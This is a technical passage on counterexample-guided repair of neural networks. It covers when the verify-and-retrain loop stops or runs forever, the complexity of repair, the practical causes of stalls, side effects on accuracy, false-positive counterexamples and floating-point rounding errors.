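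Margins and tolerances change the conclusion slightly. With a margin τ, the removal step solves a relaxation of a stricter problem, which requires g to be at least τ on all of X. The final objective value then lies between the minimum of the original problem and that of the stricter one. With a tolerance ε, the final objective value is no higher than the minimum for a true repair, but the result may violate the property by up to ε.

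### Models whose worst input is always a corner

The simplest guarantee that the loop stops applies when g is linear in the input x and the input set is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides such as a triangle or a box. Linear regression models meet the linearity condition if the property sets a linear limit on the output. So do linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU.

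Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. If g is linear in x, its value at a point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. An optimal verifier can therefore always return a corner. The removal step has made g zero or more at the corners already on the list, so each new counterexample must be a corner that is not yet listed. A polytope has finitely many corners, so the loop must stop. For example, a box with five inputs has 32 corners, so there are at most 33 repair steps, with 32 that each find a new corner and one that finds nothing.

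The argument still holds when inputs tie for the lowest value. If the lowest value occurs along a whole edge or face, the verifier may return a point in the middle of it, and g is then constant on that face. If a later step returned another interior point of the same face, g would again be constant there. The constraint at the first point already guarantees g ≥ 0 at that point, and so on the whole face, which means the later point could not be a counterexample. Each face therefore supplies at most one such counterexample. A box with d inputs has 3^d faces, counting the corners, the edges and the box itself, so the number of steps stays finite.

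The theorem puts no condition on the cost J or on how g depends on the weights. The limit on the number of repair steps is therefore the same for a deep linear network, even though multiplying the weights of its layers makes the removal step a non-convex problem. If no repair exists, no acceptable weights remain after finitely many corners, and the loop stops with a proof that the task is impossible.

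Boetius and colleagues extend the result to single neurons. Here g must be continuous and monotone in each input separately, meaning that as one input increases and the others stay fixed, g either never decreases or never increases. The direction can depend on the other inputs. For example, the product x₁·x₂ increases with x₁ when x₂ is positive and decreases with x₁ when x₂ is negative. Single ReLU neurons have this property, as do sigmoid neurons, which turn a weighted sum z into 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and serve as linear classifiers.

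For such a function on a box, any worst input can be moved to a worst corner one coordinate at a time. Moving a coordinate to whichever end of its range does not raise g leaves g unchanged, because g was already at its minimum. Once every coordinate has been moved, the input is at a corner where g is equally low. If the search always finishes with these moves, every counterexample is a corner, and the loop stops for the same reason as before.

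The box matters because on other shapes, a function that is monotone in each input can have its minimum away from the corners. For example, −x₁·x₂ is monotone in each input on the triangle where x₁ and x₂ are at least zero and add up to at most 1. Its value is 0 at all three corners, but its minimum is −1/4, at the midpoint of the longest side, where x₁ = x₂ = 1/2.

The argument fails with just two ReLU neurons. The sum max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) is the distance from x to 0.5, so on the interval from 0 to 1 it is lowest in the middle. If the weights determine where this minimum lies, changing them can move the worst input, so there is no fixed, finite list of candidates.

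Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the loop eventually stops, and its limit may be useless for predicting when. For a linear classifier of digit images, the box has 2^784 corners, although the worst one is easy to find because the sign of each pixel's weight determines that pixel's value.

### Repairing database indexes without a loop

When there are few corners, the loop is unnecessary, because one can write down the constraint at every corner from the start and solve a single optimisation problem. Boetius and colleagues did this for the second stage of their learned database indexes. A database uses such an index to find the position of a given number, the key, in a sorted list. A small network first picks one of ten linear models, and that model predicts the key's position.

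The team built ten such indexes, each for 190,000 random integers between zero and one million, which gave 100 linear models to repair. The specification contains one property for each key that a model handles, so each model has to satisfy roughly 19,000 properties. Each property covers all integers between the previous key and the next one, and requires the predicted position to be within 100 places of the key's true position. A second version of the specification allowed an error of 150 places.

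With one input, the input set of each property is an interval whose corners are its two ends. The specification becomes a list of linear inequalities on two unknowns, the slope and the offset of the line. The objective is the mean squared error of the predictions, which is quadratic and convex, so a quadratic programming solver finds the best repair directly.

| Method | Error bound 100 | Error bound 150 |
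|---|---|---|
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |

These success rates include models that satisfied their specification before any repair. Ouroboros, a 2021 tool, adds counterexamples to the training data and refits the line, so it may leave some of them uncorrected.

Quadratic programming is exact apart from its margin of 0.01, so for the 28 of 100 models it failed to repair, no straight line meets the error bound of 100 with that margin. SpecRepair failed to repair 14 models that can be repaired, and Ouroboros failed to repair 42.

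The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two loops. The team allowed SpecRepair only two repair steps and Ouroboros five, and used its own version of Ouroboros because the original code was not public. SpecRepair also had to fit the lines by gradient descent, with 150 iterations per removal step. The gap reflects the limits of those settings and removal steps, and is not evidence that either loop would have run forever. The corner theorem rules that out for these models if every step is exact.

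### An unbounded input set can keep the loop running

The corner theorems need a bounded input set. Without one, an optimal verifier and an exact removal step do not guarantee that the loop stops. Boetius and colleagues show this with a problem that has a single weight θ and this requirement:

```
max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1   for every real number x
```

The cost is max(0, −θ), and g is the left side minus 1. Any weight of −1 or less meets the requirement, because the second term alone is then at least 1. No larger weight does, because for every x above θ the first term is zero and the second is less than 1. The best solution is therefore θ = −1, with a cost of 1.

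The loop never finds this solution. The objective is 0 for every weight of zero or more, so the first removal step can return θ = 0. Both terms are then zero for every x ≥ 0, and g has its lowest value there, −1. Suppose the search returns x = 0. The removal step now needs a weight for which the left side is at least 1 at x = 0. Both −1 and 1 satisfy this, but the objective is 1 at −1 and 0 at 1, so the step returns θ = 1. The search then returns x = 1, the removal step returns θ = 2, and both values keep increasing without end. After N counterexamples the weight is N, which is N + 1 away from the solution.

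The loop runs forever however ties are broken, because every worst input is at least as large as the current weight, and every weight with J = 0 that corrects it is larger than that input by at least 1. The lower bound J(θ_N) therefore stays at 0, although a true repair has J = 1. Adding a margin doesn't help, because it only makes the weight increase by more at each step. The counterexamples are at least 1 apart, but x is unbounded, so there can be infinitely many of them. If x could range only from 0 to 10, the loop would stop after at most 11 counterexamples.

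This function is an unusual network because the same weight occurs in two places with opposite signs. Boetius and colleagues therefore add a conventional, fully connected network with two hidden neurons and two outputs, in which the repair may change only one offset. The offset rises from 2, although setting it to 1 would solve the problem. In a third version, the repair may change two weights. Some runs then stop because the removal step happens to set the weight on the input to zero, but this is not guaranteed.

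A loop that retrains by gradient descent would fail even sooner on these examples, getting stuck at the first removal step. The worst inputs lie where g is flat, so the gradient gives no direction for changing the weight.

Specifications used in practice rarely have this problem. Katz and colleagues wrote φ2 with open-ended ranges, such as "at least 55,947.691 feet", but each ACAS Xu network accepts inputs only from a bounded region, so the input set is still bounded.

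### Mild counterexamples can keep the loop running

The second kind of failure needs neither an unbounded input set nor a complicated model. It occurs in the earlier one-weight example, θ − x ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1 at the cost |θ|, which the loop solves at once if the verifier is optimal. Boetius and colleagues consider an early-exit verifier whose Nth counterexample is

```
x_N = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)
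```

The sequence begins 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3. Among the weights that correct all of the first N inputs, the one that minimizes the repair objective equals the largest of those inputs, so θ_N = x_N. The next input is slightly larger than this weight, so it is another genuine counterexample. The verifier correctly returns it, yet the weight approaches 1/2 and never gets near 1.

The size of the violations shows what goes wrong. Before the Nth search the weight is 1/2 − 1/(N + 1), so the violation at the input found is

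```
1/(N + 1) − 1/(N + 2) = 1/((N + 1)(N + 2))
```

The worst violation is still the one at x = 1, and it equals 1/2 + 1/(N + 1).

| Search | Weight before it | Counterexample found | Violation found | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1667 | 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.8333 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.4091 | 0.4167 | 0.0076 | 0.5909 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 | 0.0001 | 0.5099 |

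Each removal step raises the weight by exactly the violation found. The repair needs a total rise of 1, but the violations add up to only 1/2 even over infinitely many steps, so the loop never completes the repair.

A real verifier would be very unlikely to produce this sequence. One that picked violating inputs at random would, on average, halve the distance between the weight and 1 in each step. The weight would then approach the right value but almost certainly never reach it exactly. This may partly explain why early-exit search has caused no endless loops in experiments.

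### Approaching a solution without reaching it

When the loop never stops, the weights may stay away from every repair, as in both examples above, or they may come arbitrarily close to the best repair without reaching it. Only the first case is a serious practical problem, because allowing a small tolerance makes the loop stop in the second.

Mathematicians have known since 1976 that the weights converge in this sense under fairly general conditions. The cost and g must be continuous, the weights and inputs must lie in closed and bounded sets, and both steps of the loop must find global optima. *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (Harwood, Papageorgiou and Trespalacios, 2019) gives a version of the proof for semi-infinite programs, which are problems, such as repair, with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints. Suppose the loop never stops, and let x_k be the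 counterexample that the search finds for the weights θ_k.

1. The weights lie in a bounded set, so infinitely many of them crowd around some limit θ*.
2. Take two of these that are very close together, θ_k and a later θ_m. The later weights satisfy g(θ_m, x_k) ≥ 0, because x_k is on the list by then.
3. Since g is continuous, g(θ_k, x_k) can be only slightly below zero. The violations found near θ* therefore shrink towards zero.
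4. An optimal verifier returns the worst violation, so the worst violation shrinks towards zero too, and θ* satisfies the property everywhere.
5. No removal step costs more than the best repair, so θ* doesn't either. It is therefore a best repair.

The quality of the search matters only in step 4. In the example with counterexamples below 1/2, steps 1 to 3 all hold and the violations found shrink to zero. But the worst violation stays above 1/2, so the violations found don't indicate its size.

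Harwood and colleagues wrote their note to correct a lemma that Mitsos published in 2011, according to which it is enough for the search to find any violation. Their counterexample maximises θ between −1 and 1 subject to 2θ ≤ y for every y between −1 and 1. The correct answer is θ = −1/2. If the search returns y = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, θ takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and converges to 0 instead.

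They also prove that the search need not find the worst input, as long as it always returns one whose violation is at least α times the worst, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. Step 4 still works because the worst violation is at most 1/α times the one found, so both shrink together. In the table above, the violation found falls from 17% of the worst to 0.02%, so no fixed α satisfies this condition.

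A branch-and-bound verifier could apply this condition because it keeps both the worst value found so far and a lower bound on g. In the earlier example of a network that outputs the larger of two inputs, the first relaxation proved that g is at least −0.7, and running the network gave −0.2. The violation at that input is therefore at least 2/7 of the worst one, so with α = 0.25 the verifier could stop there without splitting. This rule would keep the convergence guarantee of optimal search and much of the speed of early exit.

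If the search always returns an input with a fixed fraction of the worst violation, the loop is guaranteed to converge but may never stop. For the network θ − x, a search that always returns an input with half the worst violation gives x = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. The weight θ follows these values towards 1 but never reaches it, whereas an optimal verifier would finish after one counterexample.

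Optimal search can have the same effect in other problems. The following one is not a network: choose the largest θ between 0 and 2 such that

```
2 − 2xθ + x² ≥ 0   for every x between 0 and 2
```

For a given θ, the left side is lowest at x = θ, where it equals 2 − θ². The largest acceptable θ is therefore √2, about 1.414214. The loop starts at θ = 2 and finds x = 2, where the left side is −2. The constraint at x = 2 reads 6 − 4θ ≥ 0, which gives θ = 1.5. In general, a counterexample at x leads to the new value

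```
θ = (x + 2/x) / 2
```

This is the Babylonian method for computing square roots. The values are 2, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.414216 and so on. Each is a fraction of whole numbers, so none can equal √2, which is irrational. The loop therefore runs forever, even though the problem has one unknown, every constraint is linear in it, and both steps are exact.

With a margin of 0.001, the loop stops at the fourth value. The values are 2, 1.4998, 1.4163 and 1.4139. At 1.4139 the left side is positive for every x, but the result is about 0.0004 below the best possible one. A tolerance of 0.001 also stops the loop at the fourth value, but that value is 1.414216, which still violates the requirement by about 0.000006.

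Schmid and Poursanidis prove that this pattern holds in general for convex problems with a strictly convex cost. Without a margin, a loop that does not stop converges to the unique solution, and with any positive margin it stops after finitely many steps. The example fits their theorem because minimising (2 − θ)² gives the same values as maximising θ. Both steps may be slightly inexact as long as the errors shrink quickly enough. The loop may also discard old counterexamples at which the current solution strictly satisfies the constraint, but this is safe because the problem is convex, and network repair is not.

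None of these results limits how long convergence takes. In *Convergent Algorithms for a Class of Convex Semi-Infinite Programs*, Cerulli, Oustry and colleagues prove a limit for the narrower class of problems whose constraints are quadratic in x. If the objective is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, and some solution satisfies every constraint with room to spare, then after k steps the objective is within C/(k + 2) of its optimal value, where C is a constant. Ten times as many steps therefore make the guaranteed error about ten times smaller. The Babylonian example converges much faster than that.

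These loops never quite reach a repair because the removal step always picks the weights with the lowest objective value that its list of counterexamples allows, and these tend to lie just outside the set of true repairs. *A Feasible Point Adaptation of the Blankenship and Falk Algorithm* (Tsoukalas, 2011) avoids this with a variant of the 1976 method that looks for any solution whose objective value is at most a chosen target, or proves that none exists. Under mild assumptions, it finishes after finitely many steps. Repeating it with different targets then narrows down the lowest objective value to any desired precision. For repair, this would mean first choosing an acceptable loss of accuracy and then taking any correct network within it.

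### Networks with bounded input sets

These results don't cover the case that matters most in practice. Local robustness and φ2 both have bounded input sets, and the models are networks with many neurons. In 2023, Boetius and colleagues considered networks whose weights may all change, with a bounded input set, an optimal verifier and no margin. They could neither prove that the loop must stop after finitely many steps nor find a case in which it runs forever. The corner argument fails because the worst input can lie anywhere in the set and can move. Their example of an endless loop doesn't apply either, because counterexamples in a bounded set can't diverge to infinity.

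The counting arguments show that the loop stops for any positive tolerance if the weights have fixed limits and every removal step succeeds. Under these conditions, the only open question is whether it also stops when the tolerance is zero.

A very small network shows that exact stopping can fail. It has one input between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and the output

```
0.5 − max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − θ)
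```

The output must not be negative. Suppose first that the repair may change only θ, which is originally 1, and must minimize |θ − 1|. As x grows, the output falls until x = θ and then rises. The worst input is therefore x = θ, where the output is 0.5 − θ, so the best repair is θ = 0.5.

The first search returns x = 1, where the output is −0.5. For any θ below 1, the output at x = 1 is 1.5 − 2θ, so the removal step lowers θ to 0.75. The next search returns x = 0.75, and the removal step lowers θ to 0.625. Every counterexample x leads to θ = (x + 0.5)/2, which halves the distance to 0.5. The sequence 1, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, … never ends, even though the search is optimal and every removal step is exact.

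This can remain true when the other six weights and offsets are also free to change. Suppose that a change to any of them carries ten times the penalty of an equal change to θ. Since θ = 0.5 is a repair with a penalty of 0.5, no removal step incurs a larger penalty, so the other six can change by at most 0.05 in total. If they change by a total of s, restoring them reduces the penalty by 10s and lowers the output at any listed input by at most 2.05s. Any violation v that reappears is therefore at most 2.05s.

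Lowering θ removes these violations again for less money. Let a and b be neighbouring values in the sequence, with θ between them and b the lower one. The listed input a has the output 2(b − θ), so θ is at most v/2 above b. If b is also on the list, its output is 0.5 − b, so b is at most v above 0.5. Lowering θ by at most 1.5v, or about 3.1s, therefore satisfies every listed constraint. If θ is 1 or more, the violation at x = 1 is at least 0.5, and the same limit on the extra cost holds. This cost is less than the 10s saved, so the cheapest choice never changes the other six numbers, and the loop produces the same endless sequence.

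Exact stopping therefore cannot be proved for every combination of network, bounded input set and cost. The example depends on a cost that treats the weights unequally, which the 2023 definition of repair allows. It does not show whether the loop always stops when the cost is the training loss or the plain distance from the original weights. The example is also harmless in practice, because a margin of 0.01 ends the loop after six counterexamples, and without a margin, rounding in 64-bit arithmetic ends it after about fifty.

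Later proofs that the loop stops mostly assume that something is finite. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) applies the loop to systems that learn by trial and error, and repeats that a loop with a verifier produces a safe system if it stops but has no general guarantee of stopping. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves that its repair procedure ends, assuming that the controller runs for a fixed number of time steps, the search has finitely many branches at each step and the sets of constraints are finite. These assumptions exclude the continuous case that Boetius and colleagues asked about.

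*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether a repair exists that changes at most k weights. If the weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every challenge?" over finitely many options. If the weights can be any real numbers within linear limits, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ, a class of similar questions about real numbers. The paper conjectures that both problems are among the hardest in their class. It notes that repair tools usually search over real numbers and round the result afterwards, and recommends stating which of the two problems a tool solves.

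If the weights are restricted to a finite grid, the loop must stop, even with an early-exit verifier. Each counterexample rules out at least the weights that produced it, so no set of weights can come up twice. If θ in the small network above must be a multiple of 0.01, the loop gives 1, 0.75, 0.62, 0.56, 0.53, 0.51 and 0.50, and then stops. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,305 weights and offsets of 32 bits each, the same argument gives an upper bound of 2^425,760 steps.

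## Where repair loops stall in practice

Repair could in theory loop forever, but the failures seen so far have had other causes. In the 2023 experiments, Boetius and colleagues traced every failed repair to a timeout or to a removal step that could not correct its list of counterexamples. They set no limit on the number of repair steps for neural networks, and no run took a very large number of steps with either kind of verifier. Endless looping is therefore probably not why a repair stalls, although the evidence is incomplete because a run that spends three hours on a few slow searches has no time for a long series of steps.

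A repair loop can finish and report success, yet leave a network that has lost accuracy, satisfies the wrong property, or violates the intended one because of rounding errors.

### No suitable weights, or none found

When a removal step fails, either no network weights correct all the listed counterexamples, or such weights exist and the optimiser has missed them. Training looks the same in both cases because the penalty weights keep doubling and some violation remains.

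All the failures to remove counterexamples in 2023 came from the small networks for database indexes and collision detection. Suitable weights existed in at least some of these cases, because repair with counterexamples from another search method produced a network that satisfied the whole specification. Apart from the margin of 0.0001, those weights also correct the list of counterexamples that the failed run could not remove. The collision detection runs stopped training on convergence or after 5,000 iterations, and convergence shows only that gradient descent found no better weights nearby.

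For the linear models in the database indexes, quadratic programming could be used to check whether a suitable model existed when repair failed. At the tighter error bound, none existed in two thirds of SpecRepair's failures, and SpecRepair had missed one in the rest.

Proving that no suitable weights exist is usually infeasible for a deep network, but one kind of contradiction is easy to check for before repair starts. Suppose a specification requires local robustness with radius 0.03 around two images with different labels, and no pixel differs by more than 0.06 between them. The boxes of allowed perturbations around the two images then overlap, and every image in the overlap has to belong to both classes. A network can satisfy both properties only if the two class scores tie exactly, so no network can satisfy them if the specification also requires a positive margin.

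If no suitable weights exist, more training will not help, and the options are to loosen the property, lower the margin, let the repair change more layers or use a larger network. If suitable weights exist but the optimiser cannot find them, it can help to restart from different weights, supply different counterexamples or use an exact solver to repair one layer. Restarting is also an easy way to check whether suitable weights exist, because a single success proves that they do.

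### How hard it is to decide whether a repair exists

There is probably no quick general test for whether a repair exists. Verification means checking whether every input satisfies the property. Repair also involves determining whether any weights make this true, and *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this addition moves the problem up a level in difficulty.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places repair in Σ₂ᴾ for weights on a finite grid and in ∃∀ℝ for real-valued weights. In both cases, the problem is to decide whether some choice of weights gives an acceptable output for every input. A verifier can check any one choice, but there are about 3 × 10^40 ways to choose three weights of an ACAS Xu network and give them new 32-bit values, far too many to check one at a time.

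If the weights can be any real numbers, the conditions of the game also contain products of unknowns. For example, a network with one hidden neuron might have the output v·max(0, w·x). The weights v and w are fixed while searching for a violation, so the output is linear in x as long as the neuron stays active or stays inactive. Both weights are unknown during a repair, and a mixed-integer linear program cannot express the product v·w exactly.

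The same paper shows that such products make a problem hard even without ReLUs. If every neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged, polynomial-time algorithms can verify the network. But deciding whether some weights within given ranges lead to a violation is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is exactly as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

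Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) had already proved, in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, that ordinary training is ∃ℝ-complete when framed as deciding whether some weights bring the total error below a threshold. They think this helps explain why SAT solvers and integer programming, which can solve many large NP-complete problems, seem to be of little use for training. A removal step is a problem of the same form, since it requires finding weights that meet finitely many conditions at fixed inputs.

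These results concern the worst case, and the exact difficulty of repair is unsettled. The 2022 paper calls the problem complete for its class, meaning as hard as any other problem in it, but the 2026 paper only conjectures this. It is clearer that linear and mixed-integer programs work again if a repair changes a single layer, because unknown weights then never multiply each other. However, some violations can't be removed by changing only that layer.

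### Violations on a flat part of the network

Gradient-based removal also fails where g is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights don't change g. The small network of Goldberger and colleagues has this problem if the removal step requires a margin. On the input (3, 4), its first hidden neuron receives −5 and outputs 0. Suppose training has lowered the weights into the second hidden neuron until it also receives slightly less than zero. Both scores and g are then 0.

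With a margin of 0.1 the removal step has to continue, but the gradient of g is zero for all eight weights. Each output weight multiplies a zero, so changing it has no effect. A small change to a first-layer weight leaves both neurons inactive. Doubling the penalty weight doesn't help, because the gradient stays zero.

Most networks also have offsets in the output layer, and the gradient with respect to these is nonzero, since raising the offset of the correct class raises g. But the offset shifts that class's score by the same amount on every input, so a repair that relies on it can greatly reduce accuracy. A repair restricted to selected weights may not be able to change the offsets at all.

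The problem is easy to recognise if the training log includes the size of the gradient, because the violation stays constant while its gradient is zero. A restart can help because other neurons may be active at the counterexamples. A method that needs no gradient can also help, such as the evolution strategy in SHARPEN or a solver that considers both states of each neuron. Gradient-based searches for counterexamples can also fail in flat regions.

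### The final proof of absence

A repair loop may find a new counterexample every minute for a while and then find none for hours. This can be a good sign, because the network may already satisfy the property while the verifier still has to prove it.

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) verified a network that looks for new wildfires in aerial infrared images. One property requires the network to detect a fire however the sensor blurs it. The search covers only four numbers: two for the fire's position within a pixel, one for the amount of blur and one for the fire's intensity.

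The verifier found a counterexample in 212 queries, which took 43.5 seconds each on average. In 548 queries it had to prove there was none, which took 8,014 seconds each on average, or more than two hours. The two groups involve different background images, so the ratio of 184 to 1 is only a rough guide to how much longer queries take at the end of a repair. A simpler property, in which only the fire's intensity varies, took less than five minutes per query.

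A repair that barely satisfies its property is harder to prove correct. For example, the earlier network outputs the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, and the first relaxation gives its output an upper bound of exactly 1.5. This proves without any split that the output never exceeds 1.5, but the verifier has to split to prove a limit of 1, which the network also satisfies. A larger margin in the removal step can therefore shorten the final proof, although it raises g at the listed counterexamples and not necessarily elsewhere.

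Several methods reuse earlier work:

- *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts the new search from the old branching tree, which it first modifies according to how useful each split was.
- *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) verifies a network whose weights are ranges instead of single numbers. The result stays valid as long as the new weights remain within these ranges. If only the last layer has changed, a separate method recomputes just what depends on that layer.
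- *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) records combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out, and skips them in related queries.

The first method can start from any finished search, even one that ended with a counterexample. The second needs a proof to start from. A loop with a single property doesn't have one until the end, so the second method is better suited to specifications with many properties. If a specification covers 25 images, the network may be robust around 20 of them early on, and the verifier can reuse those 20 proofs each time the weights change. The recorded combinations can also help while the weights stay the same. If a combination rules out values of g below 0, it also rules out values below −1, so a verifier searching for deeper violations can skip it.

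A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a lower bound on g throughout its search, so a run that times out is still useful. If the bound is −0.01 at that point, no input violates the property by more than 0.01, which may be good enough.

### A growing list of counterexamples

Removal steps tend to get slower as the list of counterexamples grows. Each search can add one constraint for every property that still fails, so a specification with 25 properties can produce up to 250 constraints in ten searches.

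How much a growing list of counterexamples slows repair depends on the removal method. In penalty training, each counterexample is another input to run through the network, so the computation per update grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Quadratic programming handles long lists well if all the constraints are linear. The models in the database indexes had about 19,000 properties each, and the solver handled all their constraints at once.

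Repair becomes difficult when each counterexample adds a choice. Repairing φ2 in the output layer requires choosing among four scores for each counterexample, so twenty counterexamples allow 4^20, or about a trillion, combinations. Goldberger and colleagues' method scales even worse because it needs another copy of the network for each counterexample.

Deleting old counterexamples is risky because their violations can return. Keeping the full list but enforcing only part of it at first is safer. The removal step corrects a few counterexamples, runs the network on all the others, which takes very little time, and adds any failures to the set it enforces. It repeats this until none fails. This is a smaller version of the repair loop, and it must end if each correction succeeds, because the list is finite. If each correction also finds the lowest cost J, the result is as good as if the solver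 had enforced the whole list from the start.

### Damage elsewhere in the network

A repair loop can also finish on time but harm the network. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects for 16 methods on five image classifiers, from a small digit network to a 249-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The methods correct misclassified images, and the study did not verify the results over whole regions, so it is evidence about changing weights rather than about complete repair loops. The study did not test SpecRepair.

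| Part of the network that changes | Average relative change in accuracy | Errors corrected | Test inputs newly misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network (6 methods) | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Single layers (2 methods) | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons (8 methods) | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Methods that retrain the whole network appear best in averages that exclude five cases in which accuracy fell by more than 10%. All five cases involved these methods, so the averages overstate their performance. A method corrected more than 5% of the errors without any loss of accuracy in only 11 of the 63 remaining cases.

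A repair can introduce many new errors while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Editable Training, which prepares a network for later corrections, fixed 36.49% of the errors in one case but introduced new errors on 12.39% of the test inputs. The figures match the study's results for CIFAR-10S, a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey images, on which the original network was right 65.54% of the time. At that accuracy, the corrected errors amount to about 12.6% of all test inputs, nearly the same share as the new errors.

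Repair can also harm other properties. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to typical failures, made the networks easier to fool with adversarial attacks in every test. On a dataset of faces, 3M-DNN worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44.06%, though only from 0.020 to 0.029. GenMuNN, a genetic algorithm, caused almost no damage but corrected nothing on four of the five datasets.

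You et al. suggest combining the old and new networks after the repair, for example by averaging their confidence in each class. In the case they describe in detail, this reduced the harm to fairness and robustness and the number of new errors, while accuracy stayed relatively high. However, the combined network can violate a property that was proved for the repaired one. If g is −4 in the original network and 0.1 in the repaired one, averaging the scores gives −1.95, and the violation is back. The combined network therefore needs its own verification.

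It is better to limit the damage while removing violations. Boetius and colleagues recommend matching the initial penalty weight to the size of the violations, so that the penalty doesn't dominate the objective J from the start. They expect this to help more than switching to another search method. Checking which previously correct inputs the repaired network gets wrong is also more informative than comparing its accuracy before and after repair.

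### Properties that ask for the wrong thing

A repair loop enforces whatever property it is given. Local robustness, for instance, requires the network to classify every image in the box around a 0 as a 0, even if some of those images look just as much like a 6.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues estimated how often counterexamples are false positives, meaning that they are not real errors. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, with about 1,000 images for each setting. A panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, then judged the counterexamples. The researchers counted a counterexample as a false positive if at least about 30% of the panel agreed with the network's answer.

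The headline rates are 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each matches the result for only one network and radius. Pooling all the reported counts gives 5.7% for MNIST (190 of 3,320 counterexamples) and 3.4% for CIFAR-10 (75 of 2,231).

The panel was unreliable. For one MNIST network, a manual check found that 13 of the 48 supposed false positives were real errors, while 44 of the 647 supposed errors were false positives. By these counts, 79 of the 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, were false positives. The paper reports 12.86%, which doesn't match these counts. The same check on a CIFAR-10 network found 5.7% false positives.

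Such a false positive is a nuisance in verification but does more harm in repair. The removal step trains the network to give an answer that a person would reject, or at least to be confident about an ambiguous image, and the loop then counts this as a success.

Afzal and colleagues reduce false positives by allowing a set of labels instead of one. If an image could be a 4 or a 9, the verifier looks only for nearby images that the network puts in some other class. The satisfaction function becomes the highest score among the allowed classes minus the highest score among the rest. For the MNIST network they checked by hand, this reduced the share of false positives to 3.2%. Across the three MNIST networks, the verifier proved robustness in 1,682 cases instead of 1,572. A set with too many labels can hide real errors, so for important properties an expert should look at a sample of counterexamples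 before any repair begins.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers prove statements about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that this difference can invalidate a guarantee. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that even a correct bound on a network's exact output may not hold for the output the deployed network computes.

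In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a tool that certifies an image if the gap between the two relevant scores exceeds L times the permitted distance. The same reasoning gives the radius τ/L around a corrected counterexample. The tool calculates without rounding, and its developers had formally verified the program. Murray nevertheless found certified images with a neighbour inside the permitted distance that the network put in a different class when it ran in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

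For three normally trained networks, these failures occurred only at distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far too small to matter. At the distances people use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none. Murray then added a million to the offset of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers produce large rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had a misclassified neighbour. With similar changes, Murray refuted 2.5% of the certificates for a network that classifies clothing and 7.9% for one trained on CIFAR-10.

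An attacker would have to tamper with the weights to cause failures on that scale. But normally trained networks were safe because most images passed the test by a wide margin, and a repair loop may stop when its worst inputs pass by only a tiny one. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just under 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so a margin of 0.0001 between two scores of that size is less than two rounding steps.

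Rounding can also stall the loop. Suppose that, for the same input, the verifier computes g = −0.00002 and the training software computes 0.00001. The removal step then has nothing to correct, the weights stay the same, and the verifier returns the same counterexample. A margin larger than the difference between the two values prevents this.

The organisers of the verification competition faced a similar disagreement. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found an accepted counterexample to it, as Ladner and colleagues explain. Since 2026 the input must meet its limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot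 refute another tool's proof.

Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region, and to require at least that much extra margin. Another remedy is to verify the program that will run, including its rounding, but Szász and colleagues argue that this takes significantly more computation. If someone rounds the weights after a repair to save memory, the earlier proof no longer applies, and the final search has to run again on the rounded network.

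### Matching symptoms to causes

The table starts from what someone running a repair is likely to see.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties keep growing, but a restart or different counterexamples lead to success | The optimiser missed suitable weights | Several restarts, longer training, an exact solver for one layer |
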